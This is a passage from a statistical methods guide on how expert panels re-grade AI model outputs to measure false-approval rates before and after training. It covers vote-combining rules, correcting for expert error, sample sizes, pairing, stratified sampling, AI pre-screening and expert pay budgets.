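The evaluator can instead calculate every rate under both standards, once counting answers without a disclaimer as failures and once not. If the false-approval rate under both standards rises after training, the finding doesn't depend on which standard is used. If it rises under only one, the developer has to say which standard it has adopted and why.

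### Combining the verdicts

Even when a dispute has a correct answer, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the experts' verdicts. Suppose three experts re-grade 100 answers that ordinary raters approved. Individually, they reject 12, 25 and 31. Eight answers are rejected by all three experts, 20 by at least two, and 40 by at least one.

The table shows the resulting share of errors among approved outputs. The last two columns show how each rule would perform with a different hypothetical panel, in which each expert independently misses 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones.

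| An answer counts as wrong if rejected by | Error share in the example | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three experts | 8% | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 20% | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| At least one | 40% | 0.8% | 27.1% |

The error share varies fivefold although no expert has changed a verdict. Pairs of experts in this example agree 79% of the time, but alpha is only 0.39.

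Requiring all three experts to reject an answer suits a developer who wants clear examples of errors to publish. Counting any single rejection works well for choosing answers to adjudicate, because it misses very few errors. A majority is a reasonable default for measuring rates. Guerdan and colleagues describe such a cutoff as a policy decision. The evaluator should also report the results under the other rules.

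Both versions of the model need to be graded with the same rule and the same number of experts. If five experts graded the outputs from after training, the "at least one" rule would reject 41% of the right answers instead of 27%, and training would appear to have caused errors that the model didn't make.

### Correcting for expert error

An evaluator who knows how often the panel is wrong can correct the measured error share. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are truly wrong. The panel misses a share $m$ of the wrong answers, and it rejects a share $a$ of the right ones, which is its false-alarm rate. It therefore correctly rejects $e(1-m)$ of all the answers and mistakenly rejects $(1-e)a$. The measured error share $q$ is the sum:

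$$q = e(1-m) + (1-e)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{q-a}{1-m-a}.$$

Epidemiologists call the second formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same formula for people who check AI answers.

Suppose training raises the true error share among approved outputs from 20% to 35%, while the panel's miss rate $m$ stays at 20% and its false-alarm rate $a$ stays at 10%. The measured share rises from 24% to 34.5%, or 10.5 points instead of 15. When the panel's error rates are constant, the measured change is always the true change multiplied by $1-m-a$, here 0.7, and the formula recovers the true values.

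Now suppose training also makes errors harder for the experts to spot, so that their miss rate rises to 35%.

| | Before training | After, same miss rate | After, higher miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error share | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Panel's miss rate | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Measured error share | 24% | 34.5% | 29.25% |
| Measured rise | – | 10.5 points | 5.25 points |

An evaluator who corrected the last column with the old miss rate would estimate a true error share of 27.5%, a rise of 7.5 points, which is half the real rise. If the miss rate climbed to 50%, the measured share would stay at 24% and the check would show no increase. Re-grading therefore detects less of the problem as the errors become more convincing to experts. A higher false-alarm rate can instead make errors appear to increase when they haven't. If the experts dislike the trained model's style and reject 20% of its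 right answers, the measured share rises from 24% to 32% even though the model makes no more errors.

The panel's error rates can differ between the two sets of outputs being compared, as studies of automatic graders have found. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked AI models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then sent either a neutral follow-up or one expressing confidence that the model knew the answer. The confident follow-up increased made-up claims by 9.3 points according to an automatic scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to a separate AI model that served as the reference. Yet the scorer had agreed with the reference on 92% of responses in a check across all the types of prompt.

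*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking Youden's J, $1-m-a$, separately for each model being graded. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, two AI judges had values of 0.09 and 0.18 for one model's answers, but 0.38 and 0.53 for another's. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the better model look worse, and the estimate looked statistically reliable.

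An evaluator should therefore measure the panel's miss and false-alarm rates separately for the model before and after training. The outputs used should be ones that ordinary raters approved and whose correctness an outside source has established. Errors that got past the raters are probably harder for experts to catch too, so a miss rate measured on all of the model's errors would be too low.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.7 makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide, and dividing by 0.3 makes it more than three times as wide, before counting uncertainty in the panel's error rates. Crayton estimated those rates from 48 responses per type of prompt, and one corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a range from −14.6 to 19.7.

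*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula gives an impossible, negative estimate when the measured share is below the false-alarm rate. If a panel with the error rates above rejected only 6% of the answers, the estimated error share would be about −6%. Either chance has produced a low count or the assumed false-alarm rate is too high for these outputs. The formula also can't correct the results of a grader who rejects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check that reported no defects in a set where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no choice of error rates could have recovered those 23 from a count of zero.

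### Why more experts don't fix a shared mistake

A larger panel helps when experts make different mistakes. Suppose each expert misses 20% of wrong answers and the majority decides. The table compares independent misses with a case where the experts all learned the same outdated guideline, so 10% of the wrong answers look right to everyone.

| Number of experts | Missed if all misses are independent | Missed if half are shared |
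|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 10.0% |

Beyond five experts, adding more barely helps the panel with the shared mistake, and alpha counts that mistake as agreement.

The correction formula won't fix a mistake that all the experts share if they also decided which test answers were right, since they would have made the same mistake there. One inexpensive check is to have a specialist who trained elsewhere review a random sample of the answers that every expert passed. If the panel already has five dietitians from one hospital, this is a better use of money than hiring a sixth from there.

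## Sample size, sampling and cost

A study with good experts can still miss a real change if they grade too few outputs or the wrong ones. Expert time is usually the largest cost, so before hiring anyone, the evaluator should work out how many outputs the experts need to grade.

### How many wrong outputs the study needs

Only wrong outputs count toward the false-approval rate. If the rate is $p_1$ before training and $p_2$ after it, the number of wrong outputs the study needs from each version is roughly

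$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 30% to 40%, the formula gives about 353 wrong outputs per version. If 39% of the outputs are wrong, the experts have to grade about 905 outputs per version to find that many.

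| Rise in the false-approval rate | Wrong outputs per version | Outputs to grade if 39% are wrong | Outputs to grade if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 90 | 231 | 900 |
| 30% to 40% | 353 | 905 | 3,530 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,374 | 3,523 | 13,740 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times the sample. In each comparison, Wen and colleagues had about 100 questions that both versions got wrong, enough to detect a rise of about 20 points but not one of 10. A developer who promises to delay a release over a five-point rise therefore needs a very large study. Better models also cost more to check, because experts have to read more right answers to find each wrong one.

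Small samples are an old problem in this field. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design for human evaluations of AI-written text in papers from a 2019 conference had three workers rate 100 items. With typical variability in ratings, that design could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Pairing, repeated graders and repeated questions

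Having both versions answer the same questions can reduce the sample size needed. Suppose that, for every 100 questions both versions get wrong, raters approve both answers to 18, only the earlier answer to 12, only the later answer to 22 and neither answer to 48. The false-approval rate again rises from 30% to 40%, but the 66 questions with matching verdicts cancel out when the versions are compared, which removes much of the noise. The study needs about 259 questions that both versions get wrong, instead of 353 wrong outputs per version.

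Pairing may not save the experts much work, though. If both versions are wrong on 30% of questions, finding 259 that both get wrong takes about 863 questions, close to the original 905. If both are wrong on only 20%, it takes 1,295. Wen and colleagues could select these questions in advance because their benchmarks already had gold labels. An evaluator who relies on experts learns which outputs are wrong only after paying to have them graded. Pairing is still worthwhile because it prevents a change in the mix of failed questions from being mistaken for a change in persuasiveness.

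The evaluator can also pair outputs by grader, so that the same person judges both versions. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used professional translators' ratings to simulate repeated studies of translation systems. They strongly recommend giving every system's translation of a document to the same rater, because a strict rater then marks all the systems down alike. In a re-grading study, one expert could judge both versions' answers to a question, in random order. Ordinary raters shouldn't see the same question twice, but each can judge equal numbers of outputs from the two versions.

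Many verdicts from one person are worth less than the same number from different people. If each rater judges $m$ outputs and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts by the same rater, the effective sample is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If ten raters supply 353 verdicts on one version, each judges about 35 outputs. Even a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts from the same rater shrinks the effective sample to about 130. Having every rater judge both versions removes much of this loss from the before-and-after comparison, because a lenient rater is lenient toward both. Repeating questions also shrinks the effective sample. If the model answers each of 181 questions five times and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 905 outputs provide as much information as about 302 independent ones.

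Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated how much this matters by resampling real ratings. In one dataset, the same people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell a good simulated model from a worse one. When they accounted for the batches, they needed 1,000 or 2,500, depending on the measure. The raters were judging toxicity, which people disagree about more than factual errors, so the increase may be smaller in a re-grading study. The evaluator can account for this effect by resampling whole raters and whole questions, rather than single verdicts, when calculating the margin of error.

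### Sampling both approved and rejected outputs

Ordinary raters are cheap enough to judge everything, and experts can then re-grade random samples of both the approved and the rejected outputs. Suppose raters approve 700 of 1,000 outputs and reject 300. Experts re-grade 300 of the approved outputs and find 103 wrong, then re-grade 100 of the rejected ones and find 50 wrong. Each approved output in the sample stands for 700/300, or 2.33, outputs, and each rejected one stands for 3:

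$$\frac{103 \times 2.33}{103 \times 2.33 + 50 \times 3} = \frac{240.3}{390.3} \approx 61.6\%.$$

Pooling the verdicts without weights would give 103/153, or 67.3%, because the experts graded a larger share of the approved outputs than of the rejected ones.

The 61.6% estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points when applied to the model's outputs in general. Re-grading all 1,000 outputs would reduce that to about 5 points but require two and a half times as many expert verdicts. Splitting the 400 verdicts between about 230 approved and 170 rejected outputs would have made the estimate slightly more precise, because only 100 verdicts came from the rejected group.

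Weights remove the bias from uneven sampling, but dividing the checks badly between groups still wastes expert time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated checks of multiple-choice answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, grouped by the confidence the model had reported. With 200 checked answers, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 points when each group contributed the same number of answers. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.46 points.

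### Why suspicious outputs aren't enough

It's tempting to send experts only the outputs that look suspicious. In the invented example below, an AI screen flags 200 of 1,000 outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and wrong | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| Approved and right | 20 | 440 | 460 |
| Rejected and wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Rejected and right | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| False-approval rate | 25% | 77.8% | 61.5% |
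| Error share among approved outputs | 60% | 32.3% | 34.3% |

An evaluator who re-grades only the outputs flagged by a screen gets a false-approval rate of 25% instead of 61.5%, because raters also tend to find the flagged errors suspicious. The most persuasive errors are mostly among the outputs that nobody re-graded. In the same sample, the error share among approved outputs is 60% instead of 34.3%.

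Re-grading only disputed outputs causes a similar bias. Suppose experts see an output only if the raters and an AI judge disagree about it, and the judge also approves 100 of the 240 wrongly approved outputs. The experts can then find at most 140 of the 240. Even with no other errors, the measured false-approval rate would be 140/290, or 48%.

An automatic judge's errors can also all go in one direction. In an audit described in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), people re-graded 60 answers without knowing an AI judge's verdicts. All 16 answers the judge had accepted were right, so an audit of accepted answers alone would have found no errors. But 10 of the 44 it had rejected were also right. The judge had rejected most of these because they were worded differently from the reference answer or used different units.

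### AI pre-screening with a random expert sample

AI screening can still save expert time if the experts also grade a random sample of the outputs it doesn't flag. In the example above, they could grade all 200 flagged outputs and 160 of the other 800, with each of the 160 representing five outputs. If the sample contains 42 outputs that are approved and wrong and 12 that are rejected and wrong, the estimates for the unflagged group are 210 and 60. Adding the flagged outputs gives a false-approval rate of 240/390, or 61.5%, from 360 expert verdicts instead of 1,000. The experts should not see the screen's flags or the raters' votes.

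*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a review of AI benchmarks, checked its automated selection of papers by drawing random samples from the included papers and from three groups that the selection had left out. The samples of left-out papers contained one eligible paper. Even one miss in a sample can indicate many more in the full set. If experts find one error in a random sample of 200 from 8,000 outputs that a screen passed, the best estimate is 40 missed errors in total, but anything from 1 to about 220 is plausible.

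Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak evidence that errors are rare. When Mazeika and colleagues found no wrongful rejections in 50 random projects, they concluded with 95% confidence that the rate was at most 5.8%. But the best AI system had succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, so the audit alone can't rule out a true success rate about three times as high. That seems unlikely given how poor most of the work was. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 projects without a wrongful rejection.

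The evaluator can include an AI judge's verdicts in the estimate, as well as using AI to choose what experts see. Suppose the judge marks as wrong 30% of the outputs that experts haven't graded. On a random sample that experts have graded, the judge marks 28% as wrong and the experts mark 36%. Adding the 8-point difference to the 30% gives an estimate of 38%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this method, called prediction-powered inference, stays unbiased even if the AI's verdicts are biased. The evaluator should calculate this correction separately for each version, as with corrections for expert error.

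How much expert time this saves depends on how well the AI's verdicts predict the experts'. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a sample-size formula that rearranges to

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-R^2)}{1-R^2\,n^*/N}.$$

Here $n^*$ is the number of expert verdicts the study would need without AI, $N$ is the number of outputs the AI grades, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the AI's verdicts predict. In Kim's example, $n^*$ is 200 and $R^2$ is 0.7. If the AI grades 2,000 outputs, the study needs only 65 expert verdicts, but it would need at least 60 however many outputs the AI graded.

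An $R^2$ of 0.7 is optimistic for judging correctness. An AI judge that catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones has an $R^2$ of about 0.5 when 39% of outputs are wrong, so it could at most halve the number of expert verdicts. Kim also warns that a small pilot can overstate $R^2$ and leave the study with too few experts. It's safer to plan with a low value.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* finds less benefit from AI judges. Only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge would have needed fewer human labels than having people check random answers. None would have on a benchmark of questions about images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored nearly as well.

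The two papers reach different conclusions because they use the human verdicts differently. The pessimistic paper uses them only to measure the AI judge's error rates. Kim keeps them as the main data and uses the judge to reduce the remaining uncertainty, so a weak judge helps little but does little harm. This makes Kim's method the better choice for a re-grading study.

### Building a budget

If $V$ is the number of expert verdicts, $t$ the hours per verdict and $w$ the hourly rate, a simple budget is

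$$\text{cost} = w\,(Vt + Gh + Da),$$

where $G$ experts each train for $h$ hours and each of $D$ disputed outputs takes $a$ expert-hours to settle. The table applies this to the study of 905 outputs from each version. It assumes that experts disagree on a fifth of the outputs that two of them grade.

| Work | Calculation | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on every output | 1,810 × 15 minutes | 452.5 |
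| A second verdict on a random fifth | 362 × 15 minutes | 90.5 |
| Training and qualifying test | 10 experts × 4 hours | 40 |
| Adjudication | 72 outputs × 30 minutes | 36 |
| Total | | 619 |

The minutes per verdict should come from a timed pilot, because a time limit can be a poor guide. At the limit of 20 minutes each, the 3,069 legal judgments that Yang and colleagues collected would have taken 1,023 hours. The recorded time was about 242 hours, excluding 56 judgments with recorded times over 30 minutes. The researchers valued this time, much of it unpaid, at $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers at partner firms and $125 for those recruited through Snorkel AI. These rates imply that the firms' lawyers contributed about 21 of the 242 hours but over 40% of the value.

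Several news reports from 2026 give a better idea of what experts earn for this kind of work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites advertised rates reported by Bloomberg. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* and *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, cover pay at Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers.

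| Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Legal experts at Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Dermatologists at Mercor | Up to $250 | Mint |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Dagens PS |

Most of these are advertised rates, and actual pay may be lower. Mercor itself compiled the average for AI trainers from job sites. Its chief executive put the company's average at about $125 an hour. At that rate, the 619 hours would cost about $77,000, and at $250 an hour they would cost about $155,000. Ordinary raters who spent three minutes on each of the 1,810 outputs at $31 an hour would cost about $2,800.

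The client also pays the recruiter. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day and had reached $2 billion a year in gross revenue by June. If both of the company's figures are right, clients pay very roughly a third more than the experts receive.

Expert grading can cost more both because experts earn more per hour and because they take longer on each item. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of grading translations. Specialists classified every error, while other graders only marked errors as major or minor and gave a score. The specialists earned twice the hourly wage and typically took 49 seconds per passage, compared with 34 for the others, so each specialist judgment cost nearly three times as much. The cheaper method ranked the translation systems about as well. A re-grading study could similarly save money by dropping error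 categories it doesn't need.

### Spending the next expert hour

If each verdict takes 15 minutes, an extra hour is enough to grade four new outputs, get second verdicts on four old ones, or double the time spent on each of four outputs. Grading new outputs reduces sampling error. Adding a second grader reduces the effect of individual slips and reveals disagreement, though a third grader may be needed to break ties. Spending longer on each output reduces mistakes caused by haste, which a second hurried grader would probably repeat.

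Suppose 20% of the approved outputs are wrong, and each expert independently approves 20% of the wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the right ones. The table compares two ways of using 600 verdicts.

| | One expert on each of 600 outputs | Majority of three on each of 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error share | 24% | 20.2% |
| Margin of error | ±3.4 points | ±5.6 points |

The larger sample is more precise, but its range of 20.6–27.4% excludes the true value. Using three experts per output nearly removes the bias but widens the range. The larger sample is better than the smaller one if the evaluator corrects for the experts' error rates. The corrected estimate is 20%, with a margin of about 4.9 points before counting uncertainty in those rates.

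How many people should grade each item depends on what the study measures. Riley and colleagues wanted each system's average translation quality, and they recommend a single rating per translation because a fixed budget then covers more documents. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied subjective labels such as offensiveness, where the goal is to learn how opinion divides on each item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, they found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are often too few, and that as many as 100 can be better than covering more items. The false-approval rate is an average, so Riley and colleagues' advice is closer to what a re-grading study needs when the question has a right answer.

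For a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator should usually use extra expert time to grade new outputs, including ones the raters rejected. Getting a second verdict on a random fifth of the outputs is enough to monitor disagreement. If the experts start to disagree more about the trained model's outputs, or often change their verdicts after a longer look, it is better to add graders or time per output, because a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting the experts' mistakes.
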